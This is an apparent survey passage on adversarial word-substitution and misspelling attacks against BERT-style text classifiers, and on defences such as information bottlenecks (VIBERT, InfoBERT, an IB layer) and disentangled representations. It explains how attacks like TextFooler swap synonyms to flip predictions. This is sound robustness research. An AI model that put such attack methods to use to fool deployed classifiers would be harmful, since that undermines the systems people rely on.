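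Suppose a dataset has 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive film reviews. The word "slow" appears in 60 negative reviews and 20 positive ones. "Unhurried" appears in 10 of each, never together with "slow", and the attacker's synonym list allows either word to replace the other. A feature that records whether a review contains "slow" predicts the label "negative", with a usefulness of 0.10 as Ilyas and colleagues measure it. The attacker can replace "slow" with "unhurried" in all 60 negative reviews, and "unhurried" with "slow" in the 10 positive reviews that contain it. Now 30 positive reviews and no negative ones contain "slow", so the feature's correlation with the label "negative" falls to −0.08, which makes the feature non-robust.

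A feature that records whether *either* word is present has a usefulness of 0.09, and no permitted swap changes it. A classifier could therefore become more robust with little loss of accuracy by treating the two words alike, but ordinary training does not encourage this. If the attacker may also misspell words, the combined feature becomes non-robust too, because misspelling whichever word appears in the 70 negative reviews lowers the feature's correlation with the label to −0.07. A word with no permitted replacement is a robust feature under a synonym attack as long as it predicts the label, even if its connection to the label is arbitrary.

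### What successful attacks exploit

Attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) attacked RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, and counted how often the original and substitute words appeared in the training data. Their attacks included two simple baselines, which replace randomly chosen words with WordNet synonyms, and a genetic attack, which evolves a population of altered texts until one fools the classifier. The results below are for SST-2, where RoBERTa's clean accuracy was 94.9%, and the factors are calculated from average log frequencies.

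| Attack | Substitutes rarer by a factor of about | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 27 | 87.2 |
| Random words, most damaging synonyms | 27 | 68.9 |
| PWWS | 7 | 57.4 |
| Genetic attack | 12 | 40.8 |

Rarity alone can't explain these results, because the random synonyms were the rarest and did the least damage. The two baselines used equally rare substitutes, but choosing the synonym that most reduced the classifier's confidence lowered accuracy by a further 18 points. Rare words still seem to help an attack, since attacks became much weaker when Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as frequent as the original word. They point out, though, that this restriction also left fewer candidates.

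People who write adversarial examples by hand rely less on rare words than automated attacks do. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) compared four automated attacks with attempts by crowdworkers. Word frequency dropped by at least 0.5 standard deviations in the automated attacks and 0.2 in the human ones. The pattern was the same among successful attempts alone, so an attack can work without a large drop in frequency.

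Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, also checked which class each word was most typical of. On AG News, the words that TextFooler replaced were relatively most frequent in the correct class 67% of the time, and their substitutes only 25% of the time. The substitutes were also much rarer, with a median of 18 appearances in the training data, compared with 736 for the original words. BERT-ATTACK chose more common substitutes, with a median of 344 appearances, but the shift between classes was similar, from 66% to 23%. Hauser and colleagues remark that nobody would be surprised if such substitutions fooled a model that only counts words.

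This is fairly direct evidence that text attacks replace words that predict the correct label with words that don't. However, the comparison lacks a baseline of random substitutes, and the class in which a rare word is most frequent may be an accident. Kuleshov and colleagues work out how often such accidents should happen. Suppose a training set has D words in total, and V of the words in its vocabulary have nothing to do with the label and each occur with probability p. The expected number that nevertheless look typical of one class is at least

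V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

Here γ is the smallest difference in log frequency between the classes that counts, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a training set of a million words, with 10,000 irrelevant words that each occur about ten times, at least about 140 of them should be twice as frequent in positive reviews by luck. For words a hundred times as common, the expected number is practically zero. In an example from Kuleshov and colleagues, "definitely" happens to appear more often in positive reviews, while "certainly" does not. An attacker can then replace "certainly" with "definitely" and push the prediction towards "positive" without changing the meaning.

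An accidental correlation of this kind is not a useful feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because it would not predict the label on new reviews. It is a bug, like other overfitting. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that other words have a real association with a class, as when spam really does mention dogs more often than cats. Word counts from the training set alone do not distinguish the two cases, but counts from new data could.

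*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) describes misspelling attacks as turning a word into one that the model doesn't recognise but that a reader would easily correct. The edit removes the evidence that the intact word provided. In BERT's case, it also introduces unfamiliar word pieces, whose effect on the prediction may be arbitrary. The lost evidence fits the definition of a non-robust feature, while the effect of the unfamiliar pieces looks more like a bug.

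Some predictions depend on a single word. When Morris and colleagues changed "film" to "films" in a review that advised readers to skip the film and buy its soundtrack, BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive, although the plural seems unrelated to the reviewer's opinion. Such cases seem to be a minority. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training sets, only 11% of the adversarial examples for AG News and 26% of those for Yelp, a set of business reviews, differed from the original by one or two words.

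Hauser and colleagues also trained BERT on extra copies of the training texts, with up to 40% of the words replaced by random near neighbours, favouring the less similar ones. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp, and clean accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that attacks succeed largely by giving the model unfamiliar text. The result also fits the feature explanation, because random replacement makes the exact choice of word less predictive during training, which encourages the classifier to treat "slow" and "unhurried" alike.

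### Spurious correlations are a different problem

A spurious correlation is a pattern that correlates with the label in a particular dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. It is easy to confuse with a non-robust feature, which is one that a permitted change can reverse, whether or not it is related to the task. In their introduction, for example, Zhao and Mao go from discussing models that rely on "superficial cues" to discussing non-robust features without distinguishing the two.

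If the negative reviews in a dataset happen to be longer than the positive ones, length predicts the label in that dataset, and an attacker who can only replace words one for one can't change it. Length is then a robust feature by the definition, although it would be useless on reviews from a source without this pattern. The word "slow" is obviously connected to a reviewer's opinion, but it is non-robust if the attacker may replace it. Whether a name is robust depends on the attack. The name of a director with many bad reviews is robust under an attack that never changes names and non-robust under PWWS, which sometimes does.

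A defence that removed every non-robust feature could therefore leave spurious correlations in place. The classifier might then rely on them more, since they would make up a larger share of the remaining features.

### Evidence that the patterns are in the text

For images, the main evidence that classifiers learn useful non-robust features came from training on pictures with apparently wrong labels. A brief literature search found no text version of this experiment, though one may exist. The premise of the text defences comes from image research. Zhang and colleagues cite image studies for it and propose that filtering out non-robust features will also help text classifiers. Zhao and Mao cite Ilyas and colleagues and say that earlier research on text had not explored discarding such features.

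A text version would be simple to run. A researcher would reword each training review until BERT gave the opposite label, store the reworded review with that label, train a new classifier on these reworded reviews and test it on unaltered ones. The outcome would be harder to interpret than with images, because a bird with faint noise added still looks like a bird, but a reworded review may have changed from praise to complaint. The new classifier could then do well by learning from words whose meaning any reader would recognise.

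Brittle patterns in the data should make an attack on one model work on others, so transfer between models is some indirect evidence of them. Kuleshov and colleagues tested transfer on Yelp with four classifiers that predate BERT. Naive Bayes adds up evidence from individual words, an LSTM processes the words in order, and the other two are convolutional networks, one of which works on characters. The table shows how many percentage points each attack lowered each classifier's accuracy by.

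| Attack made for | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word network | Character network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 43.5 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 6.9 |
| LSTM | 6.9 | 61.5 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Word network | 9.8 | 12.3 | 59.7 | 4.9 |
| Character network | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 45.1 |

Random replacements lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, so the attacks do transfer to some extent, but most of the damage is specific to the classifier under attack. Examples made for Naive Bayes, which uses only how often each word occurs in each class, transferred best to each of the other three classifiers. This suggests that the transferable damage comes largely from associations between single words and labels, as the feature explanation would predict. It doesn't establish that those associations are useful on new data, because all four classifiers may have learned the same chance associations from one training set.

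The evidence for BERT is also mixed. Jin and colleagues' attacks on BERT rarely fooled a convolutional network on IMDB, but they fooled two other models more often on SNLI. Overall, synonym attacks seem to exploit some patterns in the data and many weaknesses of individual models.

### Whether the substitutions keep the meaning

All of this assumes that the correct label stays the same. Jin and colleagues claim that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, grammar and the label a person would give it. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues report in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) that people correctly classified the examples made by their genetic attack. However, *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combined automatic measures with human judgements, found that most attacks fool classifiers but often produce unnatural text and don't properly preserve the original label.

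Whether people judge that an attack preserves a text's meaning depends partly on what they are asked. Morris and colleagues argue that asking how similar two texts are makes attacks look better than they are, because long texts that differ by a few words seem similar even when those words reverse the point. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", for example, and BERT changed its prediction from positive to negative, which a reader might well consider correct.

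Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, required sentence vectors to have a similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Attack success, original limits (%) | Attack success, strict limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
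| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. With only the other two restrictions in place, the attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time on these datasets. The search method mattered much less. On MR, replacing TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic one raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0% under the original limits, and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict ones. Many features that count as non-robust under TextFooler's usual limits are therefore robust, or at least much harder to exploit, when the attacker has to preserve meaning.

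Hauser and colleagues found another reason the usual limits are so loose. TextFooler changes a text word by word and compares each version with the previous one instead of the original, so the text can drift far beyond the nominal limit. Comparing every version with the original reduced the attack's success rate from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

They also asked crowdworkers to judge individual substitutions. Ten workers rated each pair of words on a seven-point scale, either alone or within a short fragment of text. In fragments, only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the change preserves meaning). The shares were 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-ATTACK and 3% for BAE, which also takes its candidates from a BERT model. An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every substitution is. If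 each substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack with three has a 1.4% chance (0.24³). Averaging over the actual numbers of substitutions, they estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

That figure is an extrapolation, because nobody rated the complete altered texts. It treats the substitutions as independent, though Hauser and colleagues argue this probably makes the estimate too favorable to the attacks. A bigger limitation here is that a text can change its meaning without changing its label. A review that calls a film "dreadful" instead of "boring" makes a different complaint but is still negative.

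In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people whether original and altered reviews from three sentiment datasets were positive or negative. The altered reviews came from nine word-level attacks that had fooled DistilBERT. Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. The attacks account for roughly 17 points of the 28% disagreement on the altered reviews, since participants also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the originals.

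The figure varied widely between attacks. It was 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly different from the original reviews, 74.8% for PWWS, and 71.1% for BERT-ATTACK. For both BAE and CLARE, another attack based on a masked language model, it was 55.4%, little better than guessing. TextFooler often distorts what a review says, but readers usually still see the same overall opinion, so the classifier has made a real mistake. With BERT-ATTACK or PWWS, the classifier is more often responding to a change that readers notice too. In an example from Mozes and colleagues, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into an "impertinent odoriferous" one. RoBERTa labelled the new version negative, as a reader reasonably might.

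The invented example of "slow" has the same problem. A reviewer who calls a film "unhurried" may mean it as praise, so a list that pairs "slow" with "unhurried" lets the attacker change the opinion in the review. "Slow" still counts as non-robust, because the definition applies to whatever list is used. Discarding the word would make a classifier harder to fool with swaps from that list, but it would also remove a cue that readers rely on. Training on altered texts with their original labels can cause similar harm, because some of those labels are now wrong.

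### Four meanings of "non-robust"

The text defences use the term "non-robust" more loosely than Ilyas and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues describe non-robust features as highly predictive, but their information bottleneck is meant to filter out information unrelated to the task. Zhao and Mao's Disentangled Text Representation Learning (DTRL) trains its "non-robust" branch to tell attacked text from clean text, a choice they justify partly by the differences in word frequency that Mozes and colleagues found. In Xu and colleagues' disentangled information bottleneck for text (DisIB, 2025), the discarded branch holds whatever is needed, beyond the label, to reconstruct the input.

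| Working meaning | Used in | Must it predict the label? | Must a permitted change reverse it? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label, but an attacker can reverse it | Ilyas and colleagues | Yes | Yes | "Slow", if "unhurried" may replace it |
| Information in the input that the label does not need | Zhang and colleagues | No | No | The day the reviewer saw the film |
| Information that distinguishes attacked from clean text | DTRL | No | No | Unusually rare words |
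| What is needed to rebuild the input once the label is known | DisIB | No | No | The film's title and plot |

The meanings can classify the same word differently. "Slow" is non-robust in the first sense, but it helps predict the label, so a bottleneck that preserves such information will tend to keep it. A rare substitute such as "odoriferous" can reveal an attack whether or not it affects the predicted sentiment. A film's title may be essential for reconstructing a review even if it is unrelated to the label and no permitted change can alter it.

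## Compressing the representation with an information bottleneck

If non-robust features are information that the label does not need, a defence can try to remove them by limiting how much the classifier retains about the text. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, is a general method for doing this. The classifier predicts the label Y from a compressed representation T of the text X, and training minimises

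−I(Y;T) + β · I(X;T)

The first term falls as T carries more information about the label, and the second rises as T carries more information about the text, relevant or not. The number β sets the weight on information about the text. At β = 0.1, keeping another bit about the text lowers the objective only if it adds more than 0.1 bits about the label. At β = 0, nothing limits what T keeps. Above β = 1, the best T keeps nothing, because T can't carry more information about the label than about the text.

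For a balanced sentiment dataset, an ideal T would need only 1 bit. BERT's sentence vector of 768 numbers can hold far more, including the film's title and the reviewer's exact choice of words.

### Bounds that a network can train on

The variational information bottleneck, which Alexander Alemi and colleagues published in 2017, replaces both terms with bounds that a network can compute.

The first term is I(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T), and training cannot change H(Y), which depends only on the data. For any classifier q that assigns probabilities to the labels,

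H(Y|T) ≤ E[ −log q(Y|T) ]

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary fine-tuning. It exceeds H(Y|T) by the average divergence between the true label probabilities given T and those the classifier outputs. Reducing the cross-entropy therefore raises a lower bound on I(Y;T).

The second term is the average divergence between P(T|X), the distribution of T for one text, and P(T), its distribution over all texts. P(T) is the difficult part, since computing it would mean averaging over every possible text. The variational method substitutes a simple reference distribution Q(T), usually a Gaussian:

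E[ D( P(T|X) ‖ Q(T) ) ] = I(X;T) + D( P(T) ‖ Q(T) )

A divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is at least I(X;T), and reducing it reduces an upper bound on what T carries about the text. The trainable loss is then

cross-entropy + β · E[ D( P(T|X) ‖ Q(T) ) ]

In practice, a small network takes BERT's vector and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in T. During training, the layer computes each number as μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution. If Q is also standard normal, each number in T adds a cost of

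½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

in nats. A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every text costs nothing and carries no information, since it is pure noise. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 the cost is 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. As σ approaches zero the cost grows without limit, so the network can afford to be precise only about quantities that reduce the cross-entropy enough to pay for it. Noise is what does the compressing in this method.

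### VIBERT

*Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) placed such a layer between BERT's sentence vector and the classifier and called the resulting model VIBERT. The goal was to reduce overfitting when labelled data are scarce, and the paper did not test VIBERT against adversarial attacks. VIBERT adds noise only during training and uses the mean of T at test time.

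VIBERT raised accuracy on IMDB from 79.0% to 83.1% with 200 training reviews, and by 0.2 points with 6,000. It also did better on data from other sources. After training on 6,000 SNLI examples, it beat BERT on 13 of 15 entailment test sets, with an average gain of 5.5 points across all 15.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested directly what the layer had removed. In SNLI, the second sentence alone often gives away the label because of how people wrote the examples. The researchers froze the trained models and tried to predict the label from the representation of that sentence alone. They reached 53.7% accuracy with BERT and 36.7% with VIBERT, compared with 33% for guessing, so the layer had removed most of this cue. But the cue is a spurious correlation, so its removal doesn't show that compression removes non-robust features.

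They also trained the layer with β = 0, which removes any incentive to add noise and leaves an ordinary small network. On three small datasets, this version produced more than half of VIBERT's improvement over BERT. On RTE, an entailment dataset, accuracy was 67.9% for BERT, 69.6% with the extra network, and 70.5% with both the network and compression. Comparing VIBERT with plain BERT therefore overstates what compression contributes.

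### InfoBERT

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, were the first of these three groups to use a bottleneck against attacks on text. They applied it to the word embeddings at the bottom of BERT. The information that all the embeddings together carry about a whole sentence is too hard to estimate, so InfoBERT penalises each word separately. For a sentence of n words, training maximises

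I(Y;T) − nβ · Σ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ)

where Xᵢ is a word and Tᵢ its embedding. Wang and colleagues prove that this is a lower bound on the original objective with its sign reversed. They also treat each embedding as the centre of a Gaussian of fixed width. The penalty then depends mainly on the squared distances between embeddings, so reducing it draws different words' vectors closer together. That might well help against synonym swaps, but it applies to words in general, whether or not an attacker may exchange them.

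A second theorem, meant to explain why this improves robustness, bounds the difference between I(Y;T) for clean text and I(Y;T′) for attacked text. The bound shrinks as the embeddings carry less information about the words. However, it includes a constant that compression does not reduce, and its other terms grow with the number of possible representations. More basically, mutual information does not depend on which representation goes with which label, so the difference could be zero even if an attack reversed every prediction.

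InfoBERT's other component is meant to make the sentence vector depend on words that are both useful and stable. For each training sentence, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every word's embedding and ranks the words by gradient size. It treats the words with the largest gradients as non-robust, since small changes to their embeddings affect the loss most. It treats those with the smallest gradients, often punctuation and words like "the", as uninformative. For entailment, the method discards the bottom 50% and the top 10%, which leaves about eight "anchored" words in a sentence of 20. It then trains a small network to tell anchored words from discarded ones, given the sentence vector, and adjusts BERT to make this easier. This increases a lower bound on the mutual information between the anchored words and the sentence vector.

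Unlike the bottleneck, the anchored-word component uses information about perturbations, because the gradient is the first step of an attack on the embeddings. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists InfoBERT under adversarial training. On ANLI, a set of entailment examples that people wrote to fool language models, the bottleneck alone raised a large BERT model's accuracy from 26.5% to 27.7%, and the anchored-word component alone raised it to 28.0%. All three figures are below the 33% or so expected from guessing. With both components, a large RoBERTa model improved from 33.2% to 36.2%.

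The gains against TextFooler look much bigger, but they depend on which model the attack targeted. Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler on plain BERT and plain RoBERTa, then tested every classifier on the same altered texts. The table shows accuracy on the altered SNLI examples.

| Classifier | Texts made to fool BERT (%) | Texts made to fool RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| BERT with InfoBERT | 36.7 | 45.4 |
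| RoBERTa | 56.6 | 19.4 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 59.8 | 42.5 |

Plain BERT misclassifies every text in the first column because the attack changed each one until BERT got it wrong. Text attacks transfer poorly between models, so almost any change to BERT's training would probably correct some of those errors. The fairer comparisons use texts made by attacking the other model, and on those InfoBERT gained 0.5 points with BERT and 3.2 with RoBERTa.

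InfoBERT did worse than plain RoBERTa on a later benchmark, *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). The benchmark covers five language tasks and draws adversarial examples from 14 methods, including TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-ATTACK. For most of the automatic attacks, Wang, Xu and colleagues kept only examples that fooled several models and that at least four out of five people still gave the original label, which removed about 90% of the candidates. InfoBERT averaged 46.0% on the benchmark and RoBERTa 50.2%. On the SST-2 portion, InfoBERT scored 47.6% and RoBERTa 58.5%.

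The test isn't fully independent, since the two papers share a first author, Boxin Wang, and several co-authors. If anything, that makes the poor result more credible, and the team reported the best of several settings it tried for InfoBERT. Most of the loss came from attacks on whole sentences. When an attack added distracting text such as a web address, RoBERTa's accuracy was 41.9% and InfoBERT's was 31.5%. On the five types of word-level attack, InfoBERT scored within 1.5 points of RoBERTa in either direction. Because the benchmark is a fixed set of examples, it can't show how InfoBERT would do against an attack aimed at it.

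### The IB layer

Zhang and colleagues criticise InfoBERT for compressing word embeddings at the bottom of BERT, which have no context, when the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. They therefore put their IB layer on top of BERT, where the sentence vector already includes context. The design is close to VIBERT's, but the aim is to withstand attacks. The layer's output has 100 dimensions for SST-2 and AG News and 200 for IMDB, and β is 0.1 throughout. They train the model without adversarial examples.

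They trained each model from three random starting points and attacked 1,000 texts per dataset, or 200 for IMDB. The table compares undefended BERT with BERT plus the IB layer, under attacks that could change at most 15% of the words in a text.

| Accuracy (%), BERT → IB layer | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.2 → 93.3 | 94.5 → 94.2 | 91.5 → 91.5 |
| TextFooler | 25.3 → 37.6 | 9.1 → 68.6 | 0.8 → 52.2 |
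| TextBugger | 35.3 → 46.5 | 42.2 → 70.8 | 5.7 → 58.7 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 20.7 → 32.9 | 13.3 → 60.7 | 0.1 → 38.7 |
| DeepWordBug | 39.2 → 48.4 | 25.3 → 70.0 | 24.3 → 64.3 |

The layer helped against every attack on every dataset, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The gains are far too large to be sampling error. They hold for misspellings as well as synonyms, although the layer had no information about either. Attacks also became slower, with TextFooler needing an average of 516 queries per AG News text, compared with 314 for plain BERT. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy further in every case.

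The improvement under TextFooler was about 12 points on SST-2 but more than 50 on the other two datasets, possibly because SST-2 texts are shorter. A 15% limit on changed words allows about three changes in a 20-word sentence, and those three words may be most of the evidence for its sentiment. A long review or news item usually has other words left that point to the right label, if the classifier can use them.

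Zhang and colleagues also attacked InfoBERT directly with TextFooler, and it reached 31.5% on SST-2, 65.0% on AG News and 32.2% on IMDB. So InfoBERT helps against attacks aimed at it. The IB layer's advantage over InfoBERT ranges from under 4 points on AG News to 20 on IMDB.

### Strength, width and position

In the first of three further experiments that varied the layer, Zhang and colleagues trained SST-2 models with values of β from 0 to 6. Accuracy under TextFooler rose at first and then fell. They interpret the rise as the removal of non-robust features and the fall as the loss of robust ones. Plots of T for different texts fit their explanation of the fall, since the two classes form separate clusters at β = 1, lie close together at β = 5 and have no clear boundary at β = 10.

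This sweep is the best evidence that compression matters. At β = 0 the layer is just an extra linear layer, so the improvement as β increases can't come from having more parameters. But a higher β also adds more noise relative to the signal, and we would equally expect accuracy to rise if noise during training made the classifier more stable. We also can't tell from the rise and fall in total accuracy which features the layer discarded.

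The second experiment varied the width of T from 50 to 600 numbers. Narrower layers were more accurate under attack and lost little clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack dropped sharply once the layer became too narrow. Width is a cruder limit than β on what T can carry, since a narrower layer restricts the information even without noise.

For the third, they attached the bottleneck to different layers of BERT as an additional loss. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both improved as the bottleneck moved up, which supports their decision to place it at the top. But because clean accuracy improved too, compressing lower layers most likely destroys information the classifier needs, so the result is weak evidence about non-robust features in particular.

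### The word-significance test

Zhang and colleagues also tried to show that the IB layer makes the classifier rely on better words. They scored words much as TextFooler does, but set a word's embedding to zero instead of deleting the word, and divided each score by the sum of the absolute scores in the sentence. SST-2 includes human sentiment ratings for individual words, so they could add up the scores of the words whose sentiment matches that of the sentence. For example, a good classifier should give "joyless" a large positive score in a negative review.

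| TextFooler examples from SST-2 | Sentiment words' share (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All, BERT | −7.9 | 2.7 |
| All, IB layer | 4.6 | 37.1 |
| 200 selected, BERT | −3.6 | 7.3 |
| 200 selected, IB layer | 23.7 | 92.0 |

In two sample sentences, the model with the IB layer relied on "joyless" and "slipshod", while plain BERT gave more weight to words such as "perhaps" and "the". The paper presents this as confirmation that the layer extracts robust features.

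The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the score partly measures accuracy. When a classifier mislabels a sentence, its scores for words of the right sentiment are likely to be low or negative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the share rises with accuracy. On the selected sentences, the two models' accuracies are 7.3% and 92.0%, so a large difference in the share was nearly certain. A better test would compare the models on sentences that both classify correctly.

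Sentiment words are not necessarily robust either. TextFooler usually replaces them first, as when it changed "hopelessly monotonous" to "lethally fanfare". A classifier that relies more on "joyless" is using more sensible evidence, but replacing that word may fool it just as easily. Even with the IB layer, the net contribution of sentiment words over all the adversarial examples was only 4.6% of the total influence.

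### When the brittle feature is worth more

Neither term of the objective accounts for perturbations, so if a brittle feature predicts the label better than a robust one, the objective favours the brittle one. Suppose the label is balanced and a text has two yes-or-no features. The robust feature matches the label 90% of the time, and no permitted change affects it. The brittle feature matches the label 95% of the time, but an attacker can always flip it. The two features' errors are independent given the label, and T can either keep a feature whole or drop it.

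| T keeps | Bits about the label | Bits about the text | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust feature | 0.531 | 1 | −0.431 | −0.231 |
| Brittle feature | 0.714 | 1 | −0.614 | −0.414 |
| Both | 0.829 | 1.584 | −0.670 | −0.354 |

Keeping either feature alone uses 1 bit, so the brittle one, which is more informative about the label, has the lower loss at every β. Adding the robust feature to the brittle one provides 0.115 more bits about the label but uses 0.584 more bits, which lowers the loss only when β is below 0.115/0.584, or about 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.71 it is best to keep only the brittle feature, and above 0.71 it is best to keep nothing. No value of β makes it best to keep only the robust feature.

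Keeping both features doesn't protect the classifier either. When they disagree, the brittle one is right 68% of the time, so the most accurate classifier always follows it. That classifier is 95% accurate on clean text and 5% accurate after the attack. A classifier that used only the robust feature would be 90% accurate on both. A real IB layer can keep noisy copies of features, which changes the thresholds, but a noisy copy of the brittle feature still predicts the label better than an equally noisy copy of the robust one.

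Theoretical work had pointed out this limitation before Zhang and colleagues built their layer. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) gives pairs of networks that have the same value under the objective even though one is clearly preferable, for example because it is simpler or more robust. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) notes that the objective does not change under reversible transformations of the input. Shrinking a cue to a hundredth of its size would make it much easier for an attacker with a fixed budget to flip, but both mutual information terms would stay the same. The paper therefore adds a penalty that the IB layer lacks. It is based on Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution of T changes with the input.

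Training may not isolate the robust feature even when the objective favours doing so. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, built a problem with two numerical features. The first feature's sign always matches the label, and its size ranges up to 10. The second's sign matches 90% of the time, and its size is never more than 1. The ideal bottleneck would keep only the first feature's sign, which is enough to predict the label and is harder to flip. But a network trained with the variational loss used the second feature too, and moving that feature by 1 against the label was enough to cause errors. The researchers could not identify the cause, but suggest the training procedure or the approximate loss as possibilities.

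In the same paper, Korshunova and colleagues doubt that bottlenecks make image classifiers robust at all. On handwritten digits, the variational bottleneck seemed to help considerably against a one-step gradient attack, but restarting PGD from more random points eventually drove accuracy to zero. The loss surfaces were so flat that following gradients often failed to find an adversarial example even when one existed. On CIFAR-10, some models with a related bottleneck withstood even a strong combination of attacks better than undefended models did, but the results varied widely with the random starting point, and they call their experiments inconclusive. In contrast, *IB-RAR* (2023) reports that a bottleneck penalty made image classifiers more robust both with and without adversarial training.

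TextFooler doesn't use gradients, so flat gradients can't directly hinder it. But it relies on small differences in the classifier's confidence scores, which noise or flat scores could hide. It therefore matters whether the IB layer still adds noise when the classifier is in use. VIBERT doesn't add noise at that stage, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether their layer does.

### Weak cues and noise

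The two-feature example shows what the objective can do in a bad case, but the IB layer did make BERT harder to fool. One reply to the example is that most brittle features may be weak. If the brittle feature matched the label only 60% of the time, adding it to the robust one would contribute 0.01 bits about the label and cost 0.98. Any β above about 0.011 would then remove it. (These thresholds apply to the exact objective. The trainable loss uses an upper bound on the cost, so the β of 0.1 in the experiments is not directly comparable.)

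Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues make a similar argument about superficial cues. They suggest that a classifier needs many such cues to match the performance of a few deeper features, so the deeper features take fewer bits to encode. Their success in removing the giveaway cues from SNLI gives the argument some support. But compression selects features by strength, so it would remove a weak robust cue as readily as a weak brittle one.

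The argument also assumes that the weak cues reach the bottleneck separately. In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, once a network has averaged the 1,000 weak features, the sign of the average takes no more bits to keep than the strong feature, and it predicts the label better. The IB layer comes after all of BERT's layers, which may already have combined weak cues in this way. A bottleneck on the word embeddings would act on the cues earlier, but Zhang and colleagues found that lower positions work less well.

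The other reply is that noise may help for a different reason. During training, the classifier never receives the same T twice for a text, so it has to give the correct label for many nearby values. This pushes its decision boundary away from the centre of those values. If replacing "slow" with "unhurried" moves T by less than the distance to the boundary, the prediction doesn't change. This mechanism needs no information about particular attacks, so it could explain why the layer helps against both misspellings and synonyms. It resembles the random word replacement that Hauser and colleagues used to make BERT more robust, except that the random changes happen inside the network.

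Random noise protects less well than adversarial training because it rarely samples the worst-case directions that an attacker looks for. Korshunova and colleagues note that bottleneck losses do not penalise errors on perturbed inputs, so the network can end up with a boundary close to an example in a direction that the noise rarely covers. Noise may still be enough against attacks that can change only a few words.

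If noise accounts for the gain, the layer could improve robustness without discarding any non-robust features. T might still encode whether a reviewer wrote "slow" or "unhurried", even if the classifier gives both versions the same label. Researchers could check this with the method that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues applied to SNLI. They would freeze the layer, train a new classifier to predict from T which of two interchangeable words a review contained, and compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained the same way on plain BERT.

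## Separating features with labels that mark attacked text

An information bottleneck trained on clean text can't identify brittle cues, because its objective doesn't depend on what an attacker can change. DTRL adds this information by attacking the training texts in advance. It passes BERT's sentence vector to two branches. One learns to predict the task label, and the other learns to tell attacked text from clean text. A third network discourages the branches from sharing information. At test time, DTRL classifies using only the first branch.

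### Two-branch methods for images

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) had already applied a similar design to images in *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations*. They split a network's output into a "class-specific" and a "class-irrelevant" branch. Using attacks generated during training, the first branch learned to classify both clean and attacked images, and the second learned to tell them apart. They also trained each branch to perform badly at the other's task. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 52.3%, compared with 45.5% for standard adversarial training and 50.9% for TRADES, a later variant of it. On handwritten digits, removing the penalty on information shared between the branches lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so most of the robustness probably comes from adversarial training.

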